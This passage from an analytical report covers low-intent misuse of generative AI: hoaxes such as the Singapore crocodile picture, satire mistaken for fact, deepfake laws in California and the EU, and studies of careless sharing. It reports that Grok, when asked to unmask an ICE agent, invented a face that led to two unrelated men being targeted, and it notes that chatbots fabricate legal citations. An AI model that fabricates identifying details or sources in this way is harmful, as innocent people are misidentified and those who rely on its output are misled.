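PUB tried to check the picture, but AI detection tools gave inconclusive results. The landscaper used AI again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He confessed only after a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone. PUB went to the police on 21 August and let water activities resume the next day. TechSpot describes this as a two-day suspension, but it lasted from mid-afternoon on the 20th to the morning of the 22nd, which is closer to a day and a half.

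*Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (Tan, 2026) reported in September that the police had charged the man with transmitting a false message and obstructing the course of justice. The obstruction charge concerned AI-generated photos he had deleted from his phone. He pleaded guilty in late November, saying he had made the picture for amusement and had not expected so much trouble, according to *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (CNA, 2026). On 3 December, the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail.

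Amusement is a believable explanation for the first picture, but a weaker one for his second use of AI, which came when his supervisor was already involved. He may have been enjoying himself or afraid of losing his job. A person who starts a deception as a prank can keep it up for other reasons once the prank escalates.

### The "Cat in the Hat" images

The fifth case is a trend that many people contributed to. It began with AI-generated pictures and videos of a sinister figure dressed as the Cat in the Hat from the 2003 film. In August 2026, people in Ireland and Britain shared them as evidence of a serial killer. Police assured the public that the "Cat in the Hat was not in your driveway", according to gen-ai.news' *Photos of 'Cat in the Hat Serial Killer' Are AI-Generated, Police Say* (2026). OECD's *Irish Police Debunk AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Hoax* (2026) records that Irish police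 called the images hoaxes and said that no real incidents had taken place.

The trend became more serious when it reached schools in North America. In early September, Roberson's *Everything We Know About the Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' Trend* (2026) described security scares and at least one arrest. Ten days later, Miller's *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools* (2026) reported several arrests of juveniles and said that some posters were using the images to threaten schools and students. Schools had increased security, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Turned the Cat in the Hat Into a Horror Threat* (2026). None of these articles estimates the cost.

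A picture of the Cat in a neighbour's driveway alarms only people who think he might really be there, so an "AI-generated" label would spoil the hoax. A label would do little about a post that threatens a named school, because pupils who know the picture is AI-generated can still be afraid of whoever posted it.

The teenagers who made threats are also harder to count as low-intent users. Some may have expected everyone to laugh, but others presumably wanted to frighten people. A head teacher who sees such a post can't tell which was intended and has to prepare for the worse possibility.

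Drake's *'Cat In The Hat' Trend Has Led To Arrests* describes a report from West Kelowna, British Columbia, where someone in a Cat in the Hat costume allegedly chased a teenage girl on the evening of 24 August. The images may have inspired this, but someone could have done it without AI.

### Why officials act on a picture they doubt

The first four hoaxes each needed only a harmless-looking request, such as adding a wolf to a street, which there is little reason for an image tool to block. Each picture fitted something people already had reason to believe. In the cases where it is known how the authorities found out, someone who took the picture seriously, rather than the prankster, alerted them.

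| Case | What made it believable | Who alerted the authorities | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Homeless man** | The room was the family's own | A parent | The police response |
| **Lancaster bridge** | There had just been an earthquake | Unknown | An inspection of the bridge |
| **Daejeon wolf** | A wolf really had escaped | Unknown | Later analysis of the picture |
| **Singapore crocodile** | People had seen real crocodiles that year | The maker's supervisor | Screenshots on the maker's phone |

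By the time a picture reaches officials, ignoring a true report could cost far more than acting on a false one. Leaving aside a few complications, an official should act when:

**chance the report is true × loss from ignoring a true report > cost of acting on it**

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the trains costs £50,000 and letting one run onto a broken bridge would cost £100 million. Stopping them is then worthwhile if the bridge has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being broken. A controller who is 99% sure the photo is fake should still stop the trains, because a 1% chance of losing £100 million is an expected loss of £1 million.

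A large response to a hoax does not show that officials were gullible. According to Kiolix Pulse, a Daejeon city spokesperson said that officials had no basis at the time for judging whether the image was synthetic, and that assuming it was could have caused further delay.

The same arithmetic limits what detection software can do. Suppose the controller has a tool that recognises 95% of fakes but also wrongly labels 5% of real photos as fake. If the tool labels the bridge photo as fake, the chance that the damage is real falls from 1% to about 1 in 1,900. That is slightly above the threshold, so the controller should still stop the trains. A more accurate tool could change the decision, but an inconclusive result like the one in Singapore would not help the official decide.

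Quick checks of the facts on the ground may help more. If a camera showed within ten minutes that the bridge was intact, the closure would cause a small fraction of the disruption caused by one lasting an hour and a half. Poole police advised people to verify an alarming message before calling the emergency services. Parents can do this even more easily by ringing home, and those who learn that the message was a prank have probably saved the police a journey.

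Some hoaxes are much harder to disprove than others. An inspector can see that a bridge is standing, but a search party that fails to find a crocodile has not shown that the reservoir has none. That is probably why the Singapore suspension lasted more than twenty times as long as the Lancaster closure, and why it ended with evidence from a phone rather than from the reservoir. In Daejeon, exposing the fake could not have ended the search, because the wolf was still missing.

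Repeated hoaxes make true reports less believable, but when the stakes are this high, officials should keep acting on reports long after hoaxes become common. On the figures above, the controller should keep stopping trains until there are about 2,000 fake pictures for every real broken bridge. The total harm would therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of hoaxes. Ordinary people may stop reacting to reports much sooner.

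It is uncertain how much of this harm is due to AI. As Hendy's comparison with a phone call suggests, people could send the police out on false reports long before image generators existed. Image generators make fake evidence easy to produce. A supervisor who hears that a landscaper has seen a crocodile might ignore it, but a photo gives him something to report. This plausibly explains the Singapore case, but none of the five cases shows what would have happened if the prankster had only told a story.

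### When views bring in money

The landscaper's joke at first had an audience of one colleague, while many of the "homeless man" pranksters wanted a larger audience. Some makers of fake videos are also paid for the audience they attract. Seoul Shinmun's *“잠실 시위서 중국인 경찰이 폭력”…AI로 제작한 허위영상 올린 유튜버 송치* (2026) reports that police in Busan, South Korea, had referred a YouTuber in his forties to prosecutors over fake AI videos, including one that showed Chinese police officers using violence at a protest in Jamsil, Seoul. Investigators found that he had repeatedly posted fake news on topical subjects and earned a little over 10 million won (several thousand US dollars).

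He would fit the literal definition of a low-intent user if he only wanted money from views and the harm was a side effect. But he was not a recreational user in the ordinary sense, and he differs from the man who faked the wolf in ways that matter to a threat model. Someone who jokes with workmates has little reason to do it again after a fright, while earning money from views gives a person a reason to make another video whenever one does well, and to choose subjects that make people angry.

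A platform could also remove much of his motive by withholding his advertising income, whereas the landscaper had no such income to lose. Some people's motives are mixed or change over time. A teenager may post a video of his mother's panic to amuse his friends, find that half a million people have watched it, and plan the next prank to gain followers.

### Charges, penalties and luck

Police warned the "homeless man" pranksters about laws against false reports. Knowingly filing one is a crime in Texas, and Salem police said that false emergency calls in Massachusetts can bring up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine. But the parent who makes the call believes there is an intruder, so the guilt of the teenager who played the prank may depend on whether the law covers someone who causes a false report without making it.

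Singapore's offence avoids this difficulty because it covers sending a message that the sender knows to be false, and the landscaper sent his picture to somebody. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000, or both. South Korea's charge, obstructing official duties by deception, depends more on what happened to the officials. If the man who faked the wolf posted his picture only in a company chat, his lawyer could argue that he meant to fool his workmates, not the searchers.

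Maximum penalties can give a misleading idea of what a prankster faces. TechSpot's headline about "a decade in prison" adds the three years for the false message to the seven for obstructing justice, but the court took the obstruction charge into account when sentencing him for the message. His five-week sentence was about 3% of the three-year maximum for the message and about 1% of the decade in the headline. TechSpot also says that a picture like this would not bring such a sentence in the United States, where federal hoax law may cover fabricated images that support false claims about bombings and certain other serious offences.

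There is a good case for taking the consequences into account. The canoeists lost their time on the water and the agencies paid for a search, regardless of what the landscaper found funny. The makers could also have foreseen some of the trouble. A fake wolf is funnier when a real one is loose, but that is also when people will act on it. A Korean police official said that spreading false information is not just a prank but "a serious crime that robs us of critical time". Courts routinely treat a careless driver who kills someone more severely than one who dents a fence.

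The main objection is that the consequences depend heavily on luck. Suppose two landscapers each send a colleague the same picture for the same reason. One colleague laughs and deletes it, while the other tells the supervisor, who tells the water agency. Only the landscaper whose picture was reported goes to jail. How much damage he does also depends on other people's decisions, including how cautious the agency is and how long it takes to check.

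Punishing by results may not deter many pranksters either. If the landscaper did not expect a search, he probably would not have considered a heavier penalty for causing one. News of his sentence might make others more careful, but the court passed it only in December 2026, so it is too early to know. A court that judged people by what they should have foreseen would treat the two landscapers alike, but it would have to decide how much a person joking with a workmate should foresee.

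The maker's behavior once people start to believe the hoax may be a better guide to punishment. The strongest reason for jailing the landscaper is that he used AI again to convince his supervisor and hid the evidence, when he could have ended the search by confessing. If the law were lenient to people who confess quickly and severe to those who let a search continue, hoaxers would have a reason to confess early, when it does the most good. Heavy penalties for every hoax could instead give a frightened prankster more reason to delete his photos.

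This approach wouldn't work for every hoax. A teenager may not learn that his father has called the police until officers arrive, and by the time a picture from a group chat appears in a city's emergency alert, a confession can only limit the damage. Authorities also have to find the maker before they can reward or punish him. The landscaper was easy to find because he had shown the picture to people he worked with, but whoever made the picture of the Lancaster bridge has not been publicly identified.

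## Case reports and experiments on satire mistaken for fact

Unlike most pranksters, the comedian with the video of the transport minister wants her viewers to know that it is fake. In the best-known cases, people mistook the joke for fact mainly after it spread beyond its intended audience. People who want to deceive can also call their work satire, so a rule that is lenient to comedians needs a way to tell them apart from deceivers.

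### How a joke loses its frame

Viewers recognise satirical videos partly from context, such as the account name, the caption, and what they know of the comedian's other work. Someone who reposts a video can remove all of this context without altering the footage.

The Global Filipino Magazine's *AI-generated video falsely claims Marcos took hair follicle drug test* describes a case from February 2025 in which a YouTube channel called Viral TV presented an AI-generated video as proof that President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had taken a drug test. The video was made by a TikTok user called AMP Satire, who had labelled it as AI-generated and added a disclaimer. As with the hoaxes, the story fitted something people had already heard, because a former president had accused Marcos of using drugs.

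Most people misled by a joke may never have visited the page where it began. In an invented example, 20,000 people see a parody on the comedian's own page and 1% believe it, while a million see an unlabelled copy and 10% believe it. The original misleads 200 people and the copy 100,000, so a clearer caption on the comedian's page could prevent at most 0.2% of the mistakes.

A label inside the picture is more likely to survive copying, but it may not prevent confusion. In June 2026, a Russian TikTok user posted an AI video of officials opening a new road whose asphalt, according to the caption, was "rolled out and rolled back up". A parody account on another site reposted it with an "AI-generated" label still visible in the corner. Lead Stories still fact-checked the video in *Fake Video Shows Ribbon Cutting Ceremony For A Fake New Asphalt Road* (2026). This is weak evidence of harm, since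 a fact check shows only that an editor thought some people might be fooled.

### The Pope's puffer jacket

In March 2023, a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket spread across Twitter, and many people mistook it for a photograph. Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, had made it with the image generator Midjourney. He told BuzzFeed News that he just thought it would be funny to see the Pope in such a jacket, which makes him more a recreational user than a satirist.

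Xavier had shared the picture in a Facebook group for AI art and a Reddit forum for Midjourney images, where people expected AI pictures, but Twitter users saw it among ordinary photographs. The model Chrissy Teigen wrote that she had thought the jacket was real and hadn't given it a second thought.

Her comment suggests that the picture did so well because people had little reason to check it, since it made no practical difference to them whether the Pope owned a puffer jacket. For the same reason, it is hard to name anyone the mistake hurt. The picture showed how easily a realistic image could fool people who weren't looking for a fake, but it is a poor example of the damage such an image can do.

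### The Harris voice parody

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advert for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice says that she was "selected as the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

Elon Musk, who owns X, then shared the video there with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, but didn't mention that it was a parody. The Associated Press reported that his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Viewers could find the label by clicking through to Kohls's post, but Musk's caption gave them no reason to.

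Nobody knows how many people believed the advert, and two specialists who spoke to the Associated Press disagreed. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was sure that most viewers wouldn't take it as a joke, whereas Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, thought most wouldn't believe the voice was hers. Farid still thought her voice made the video more powerful, so a parody may influence even people who know it is one.

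Kohls and Musk belong in different parts of a threat model because Kohls used the AI tool and attached the parody label, while Musk used no AI tool and supplied nearly all of the audience. Musk may have assumed that everyone would get the joke, but a reasonable person with that many followers would probably have taken a moment to add the word "parody".

### Trump asleep at the dinner

Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video, Screenshot Show Trump Asleep At White House Correspondents' Dinner*, examined a video that seems to be an altered version of real footage from the dinner. In it, Donald Trump struggles to stay awake in an absurdly exaggerated way. A satire account had posted the video on YouTube with a "Made with AI" disclaimer, but still images from it were also circulating. Such images can lose the exaggeration as well as the disclaimer.

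The exaggeration is mostly in the movement, so someone who watches Trump fight sleep for several seconds has a good chance of recognizing a comic performance. A single frame of him with his mouth open could pass for an unflattering press photograph, and people who see only the still don't see the disclaimer on YouTube.

There is no sign that the fake led to anything worse than confusion. Photographs of politicians with their eyes closed were common long before AI, and a hostile editor could always pick an unflattering frame from a real video. AI lets people make such a frame when no real one exists.

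### How often people take satire for fact

These cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The most useful figures come from older research on written satire. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, 2019) describes a series of surveys that asked Americans about false claims spreading on social media, including 23 from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. For each of eight Babylon Bee claims, at least 15% of Republicans said they were certain it was true. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe claims from The Onion, and almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had made a remark that the site invented.

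These figures are for claims that spread widely, so they are probably higher than they would be for satire in general. Respondents also judged the claims themselves, not the original articles. The surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to how people judge a joke once it circulates without its original context, but not to how many readers of The Onion mistake its articles for fact.

People can also misread satire that is clearly presented as comedy. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) reports an experiment on how 332 people interpreted *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. A satire label would hardly have helped, because everyone knew the programme was a comedy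 but disagreed about what he believed.

Labels seem to help when people don't know that the source is a humorist. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen tested three warnings on inaccurate political posts: that the publisher described itself as a source of humour, that fact-checkers disputed the post, and that other users disputed it. In an experiment with 218 people, the humour label reduced both belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people inclined to believe them. The researchers found no evidence that the other two warnings worked. A second experiment with 610 people gave similar results.

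The first sample was small, so the experiment may have missed effects of the other warnings. But the humour label could plausibly work better, because it doesn't imply that anyone lied and readers can accept it without conceding a political point. Participants also reacted less defensively to it.

In the experiments, people saw written posts with the satire label attached. A cloned voice may be more persuasive than a headline, and a label can't correct anyone's belief if Musk leaves it out. The results are therefore a good reason to embed satire labels in the file so that they stay with it when it is shared, but they give less reason to expect that labels on the comedian's own page will solve the problem.

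Correcting a false belief may not undo all the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake vids degrade political reputations even when viewers know they're fake* describes a study that used a fake video of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, giving an extremist speech against immigrants. The video was not satire, and viewers may discount a speech more readily when they know a comedian wrote it. But if parody has the same effect, a label could keep viewers from believing the speech was real and still not fully protect the politician's reputation.

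### What restricting AI satire would cost

A platform could avoid these problems by refusing all AI videos of public figures. *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?* (Öhman, 2025) gives some idea of what that would remove. In 2023, Öhman searched YouTube and TikTok for videos described or tagged as deepfakes and collected about 1,400, with just over a billion views in total. Many were commentary, tutorials or cartoons. Of the 722 TikTok videos that used a real person's face or voice, 29% featured politicians and 58% entertainers.

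He then examined 100 videos from each site more closely and found almost no political criticism. Some makers recast films with their favourite actors, one paid tribute to Elvis Presley, and others showed off what the technology could do. The most common purpose was comedy. In one popular series, AI copies of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Barack Obama play the video game Minecraft and insult each other like teenage friends. In one episode they plan a sleepover at the White House and argue about pizza.

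Öhman compares this to medieval carnivals, in which people in masks mocked priests and nobles for a day. He borrows a distinction from the writer Umberto Eco between satire, which challenges the basis of someone's power, and clowning, which doesn't. By that standard, nearly all the videos are clowning. But a video that millions of people enjoy and hardly anyone believes can be worth keeping on a platform without a political message, and moderators would be poor judges of whether a joke is profound enough to allow.

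The study can't show that most deepfakes are harmless. Someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to tag a video "deepfake", and both platforms remove some deceptive videos. Öhman did all the coding himself and inferred the makers' purposes from the videos, without interviewing anyone. Image and video generators have improved greatly since 2023.

The study shows that the burden on video makers depends on the kind of restriction. A ban on AI videos of politicians would have removed roughly 200 of the 722 TikTok videos, including harmless ones like the sleepover video. A labeling requirement would have affected the makers of those videos very little, since they had already described them as deepfakes.

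### Satire as cover for deception

The opposing worry is that a lenient rule for satire would mostly benefit people who aren't joking. A campaign that posts a fake video of its opponent can let some voters believe it's real while telling critics it was obviously parody. This excuse is easy to make, and outsiders can rarely disprove it.

In October 2025, Trump shared an AI video in which he dumps brown sludge on protesters. Asked about it, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called Trump perhaps the most effective person ever to use social media to make a point. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reports that Trump's supporters had also begun releasing AI videos in the name of parody and harmless fun. Democrats have used AI against opponents too. Wack and colleagues mention that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, used obviously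 unreal AI content to attack Trump's plans for a White House ballroom, and that Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York used realistic fakes to smear his opponent.

The sludge video is a weak example of deception, because nobody could think it really happened. People can reasonably object that a president is degrading his critics, but that is a complaint about contempt, not lying. Cuomo's realistic fakes are closer to what critics of the satire excuse have in mind.

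Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video Of Democratic Virginia Governor*, traced an AI video of Governor Abigail Spanberger to the official account of a county Republican committee in Virginia, which posted it in February 2026. In the video, Spanberger promises, with a sinister smile, never to take people's guns. The caption read "Thanks @GovernorVA" followed by a row of exclamation marks. Local Republicans would probably see the sarcasm, but the committee could have foreseen that a voter who came across the video elsewhere might think Spanberger had published it.

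Other creators describe only some of their work as satire. In August 2026, an account on X posted a fake video of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, teaching children about Israeli "colonizers". Payne (2026) reports in *FAKE Video Shows Abdul El-Sayed, Ms. Rachel Talking To Kids* that the account described its output as "Mostly satire, always entertaining". Viewers cannot tell from that description which posts are satire.

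Satire can also be propaganda. Lead Stories' *Video Does Not Show Authentic Footage Of Western Leaders* (2025) describes a video, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT in October 2025, in which AI versions of six world leaders make frank confessions. RT's caption credited "a touch of AI", so the video probably deceived few people about its origin. RT still had a political purpose, so the video belongs in a threat model for foreign influence, though arguably not in one for deception.

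### Telling satire from deception

Platforms and courts can't observe intent directly, so they need outward signs of it, such as realism, disclosure and the maker's history. A video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, is a useful test of all three. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that it showed him discussing a faster version of a real policy on zero-emission cars. The account that posted it, smart.feed, used TikTok's label for AI-generated content and named the tool that had produced the voice.

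| Video | What might give it away | What the maker disclosed | Who posted it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harris advert** | Absurd lines | Parody | A political humorist |
| **Trump asleep** | Exaggerated movement | Made with AI | A satire account |
| **Western leaders** | Implausible confessions | AI, in the caption | A state broadcaster |
| **Carney on cars** | Very little | AI-generated, with the tool named | An account not known for satire |

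Realism helps to predict who will be fooled, but it is weak evidence of intent. Parody works by imitation, so a good impression of Harris has to sound like her. The Harris advert differs from the Carney video in its content, since no candidate would call herself a diversity hire in her own advert, while a prime minister might well talk about car policy. But people disagree about what is absurd, and someone who already thinks the worst of Harris may find the advert less implausible than her supporters do.

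Disclosure also doesn't reliably separate satirists from deceivers. Every maker in the table disclosed something, including the one who made the least funny and most believable video. Suppose that 80% of satirists and 20% of deceivers label their videos. A label would then be good evidence of satire, multiplying the odds of satire by four. But if platforms began treating labelled videos leniently, deceivers would have more reason to add labels, knowing that some reposts would drop them, and a label would become weaker evidence of satire.

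The maker's history is harder to fake, because an account needs time to build up a record of jokes. It can also count against the maker. In May 2026, a known parody account altered news footage from the Oval Office so that Trump appeared to kiss a man's belly. The account later clarified that the video was a parody. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Trump Touching And Kissing Man's Belly* (2026) notes that the site's fact-checkers had already examined several of the account's other parodies. Such a record supports the claim that the maker is a humorist, but it is also some evidence that the maker knew people might be fooled.

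History doesn't help when nobody knows who the maker is or what they wanted. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show MP's question in Commons about capture of Maduro* describes a clip, viewed millions of times, in which an invented British MP asks why Israel's prime minister can't be captured and tried like the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The original had a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The maker may have wanted to make a satirical point, win views or pass the question off as real.

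A better test is whether the video would still serve its purpose if every viewer knew it was fake. The Harris advert would still amuse people who dislike her, and the sludge video would still insult the protesters. The Carney video would be pointless, because a policy announcement that everyone knows to be false isn't funny and makes no comment. The Spanberger video passes the test for viewers who understand the sarcasm, although it may have misled others. The test identifies videos for which satire is a weak excuse, but passing it doesn't excuse a satirist who ignores an obvious risk of being believed.

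### California's deepfake laws

California tried to regulate election deepfakes with two laws, which Newsom signed on 17 September 2024 after denouncing the Harris advert. AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove these deepfakes near elections when users reported them. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed them. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 required malice and covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after.

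The malice requirement gave satirists little protection, because under the statute a person acted with malice if they knew that the content was false, and a satirist always knows that. AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if they carried a disclaimer in large type. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws, and The Babylon Bee and others joined later.

The decision in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) depended partly on whether people mistake satire for fact. California argued that the law didn't cover the plaintiffs' videos because parody doesn't purport to be an authentic record. The satirists argued that the law did cover their own videos. Judge John Mendez agreed with them, finding that ordinary people had mistaken the videos for the real thing. California had itself said earlier that a voter could have believed the Harris advert,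 but when Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered it, the state's lawyer took no position.

Mendez ruled on 29 August 2025 that AB 2839 was unconstitutional. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threaten them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found that AB 2839 restricted far more speech than necessary. It punished content that was merely likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election's outcome, but allowed fakes that flattered a candidate. It also let anyone who received a deceptive video sue.

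Mendez also objected to the disclaimer, which in many cases would have filled the whole screen. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". That is a strong argument against a notice of that size but a weaker one against labels in general, since Kohls had called his own video a parody and it still reached an enormous audience. Mendez refused to save the exemption by removing the type-size rule, reasoning that the state would then require labels on humorists' work but not on more harmful fakes. This argument is less convincing, because AB 2839 prohibited many of those fakes altogether.

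Mendez suggested narrower laws, for example one against lies about when and where to vote, or one that only candidates who had been harmed could use. He also pointed to fact-checking by users, such as Community Notes on X. This can be slow. The Associated Press found no note on Musk's post two days after he shared the Harris advert.

Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Other satirists could rely on his reasoning, but other judges don't have to follow it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that he had struck down AB 2655 earlier the same month. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he did so because of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. In March 2026, Kohls's side filed a brief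 defending the AB 2655 decision.

### The satire rule in the EU's AI Act

European law relies on disclosure instead of prohibition. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied to deepfakes since 2 August 2026, requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to tell viewers that AI generated or altered it. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, they must still disclose the use of AI, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give the details.

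Much depends on the word "evidently" in the rule. The European Commission tells makers to consider a piece's style, where it appears and what its audience expects. The ordinary duty applies if viewers might find the piece's nature unclear, or if it is partly creative and partly informative. The Commission's example of satire is an altered picture of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions. An account that merely describes itself as "mostly satire" would probably not qualify on that ground alone, so the rule is harder to use as an excuse than a simple exemption would be.

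Humour that doesn't criticise anything can also be protected. The Commission defines satire as criticism through humour. The video of the presidents' Minecraft sleepover probably wouldn't meet that definition, but it could still qualify as creative or fictional. Some jokes don't need a label. For example, a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deepfake under the Act, because it shows something impossible and wouldn't mislead anyone.

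However, the rule would have done little in the best-known cases even if it had been in force. It doesn't apply to purely personal use, and the Commission's examples of personal use include deepfakes that individuals spread on social media. The person who made the image of the Pope in a jacket would therefore have had no duty to label it. Kohls would probably have counted as a professional, since his lawyers say he depends on his audience for his living. But he had already labelled his advert as parody, and at most he would have had to add that it used AI.

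Musk's repost would also have been outside the rule, because someone who only passes on a deepfake, without having controlled the AI system that made it, has no duty under Article 50. Makers also do not have to plan for viewers beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. The satire rule therefore governs how a deepfake is framed on the maker's own page, where the framing is usually intact.

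Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce, whether the user is a professional or a teenager. If the mark survives copying, a platform can detect it and restore a label that someone has left out. Article 50 doesn't oblige platforms to do this, although the Commission strongly encourages them to keep such marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels for realistic fakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks.

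It is too early to say whether this will work. The European Commission published its voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content only in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to *Always read the label*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Reed Smith.

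## Case reports and studies of careless use

Some careless users share things without checking whether they are true, such as a stranger who reposts a satirist's fake video as news, usually without knowing it is fake. Others rely on AI output without checking it, or delegate a task to an AI agent and don't supervise it. The evidence is best for careless reliance, because judges write down what went wrong. The evidence on careless sharing consists of individual cases and a large body of experiments, while the evidence on careless delegation includes little beyond individual cases.

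### Sharing without checking

On 22 August 2026, two police officers, Tom Clough and Matthew Blades, died near Middlesbrough, England, when a car going the wrong way down a dual carriageway hit theirs. Within two days, people were posting tributes with fake portraits of them. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that Cleveland Police confirmed the portraits were AI-generated and showed neither officer. The force had released real photographs of both.

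Most people who shared the tribute presumably wanted to honour the dead, though whoever made it may have wanted followers. Full Fact doesn't describe any consequences, but a family might well be distressed to see a stranger's face above their son's name.

The graphic contained an invisible SynthID watermark, which indicated that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools. A platform that checked for the watermark could have labelled the graphic before it spread. That would probably have worked better than telling people to look carefully, because a portrait of an unfamiliar man in uniform doesn't look wrong.

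The harm was more obvious in a case in Minneapolis. On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a woman named Renee Good. Users of X uploaded images of the agent and asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to remove his mask. PolitiFact (2026) found that Grok did so by inventing part of his face. Lead Stories (2026) examined a post that showed the invented face with the words "Has anyone seen this guy?"

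The picture soon circulated with the name Steve Grove. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), by the next morning people were directing their anger at two men of that name unconnected to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Reporters identified the agent as a man with a different name.

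It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. Nobody knows where the name came from, and even without AI, people could have attached it to a picture of the masked agent. The *Star Tribune* suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign, so someone malicious may have supplied the name and careless people spread it. Some of those who posted the face probably wanted to harm the agent, so they were low-intent users only with respect to the two Groves.

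### Inattention and accuracy prompts

Nobody has counted how often people share AI content without checking it, but psychologists have studied why people share false news. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts two explanations. People may not think about accuracy when they decide what to share, or they may knowingly share false claims, for instance to provoke others. Researchers can compare these explanations by testing accuracy reminders, which should help inattentive people but have little effect on trolls.

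In a typical experiment, some participants rate the accuracy of one neutral headline. They and a control group then say how likely they would be to share various true and false headlines. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments that their group had run with various prompts between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in all. On a scale from 0 (least willing to share) to 1 (most willing), the averages were:

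| | No prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **False headlines** | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| **True headlines** | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| **Gap between them** | 0.055 | 0.095 |

The prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and did not significantly change it for true ones. Pennycook and Rand also report this result as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, their term for the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. The second percentage is much larger because the gap was so narrow at first that a small change widened it a lot.

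People without a prompt were nearly as willing to share false headlines as true ones, and this narrow gap is a rough measure of careless sharing. But the researchers chose the headlines, so the experiments don't show what fraction of the posts people normally share is false.

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated a 2020 experiment in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment for headlines about COVID-19. With 701 participants, they found no significant effect (p = 0.67). Their protocol then required them to recruit more people, and with 1,583 they found an effect about half the size of the original. In one analysis of this larger sample, the data were only about 1.7 times as likely if the prompt improved discernment as if it didn't.

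Researchers have also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, researchers from both sides jointly analysed 21 experiments. The prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, although the effect of the single-headline prompt differed significantly by party.

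All these experiments measured what people said they would share. Lin, Garro and colleagues tested actual sharing in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), with randomised trials covering about 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. Advertisements reminding people to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation. The effect was about the usual size for digital advertising, which is generally small, but the reminders are cheap to show to millions of people.

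Inattention therefore seems to be one cause of people sharing false headlines, but probably not the main one. If a reminder to consider accuracy cuts this sharing by 10%, the other 90% may come from people who believed the headline, people who didn't care whether it was true, and people who didn't think about accuracy even after the reminder.

Prompts may be even less effective against AI fakes. A prompt depends on people being able to recognise a falsehood once they think about it, and Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the prompt had more effect on headlines that people considered inaccurate. Someone who pauses over a portrait of Clough has no reason to doubt it unless they look up his real photograph. Pausing might help more with the face from Minneapolis, but only if the user knows that AI can't see behind a mask.

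### Relying without checking

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court decisions about such "hallucinations". A French news headline put the total at 160 in July 2025. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, so it had grown by about five cases a day since May.

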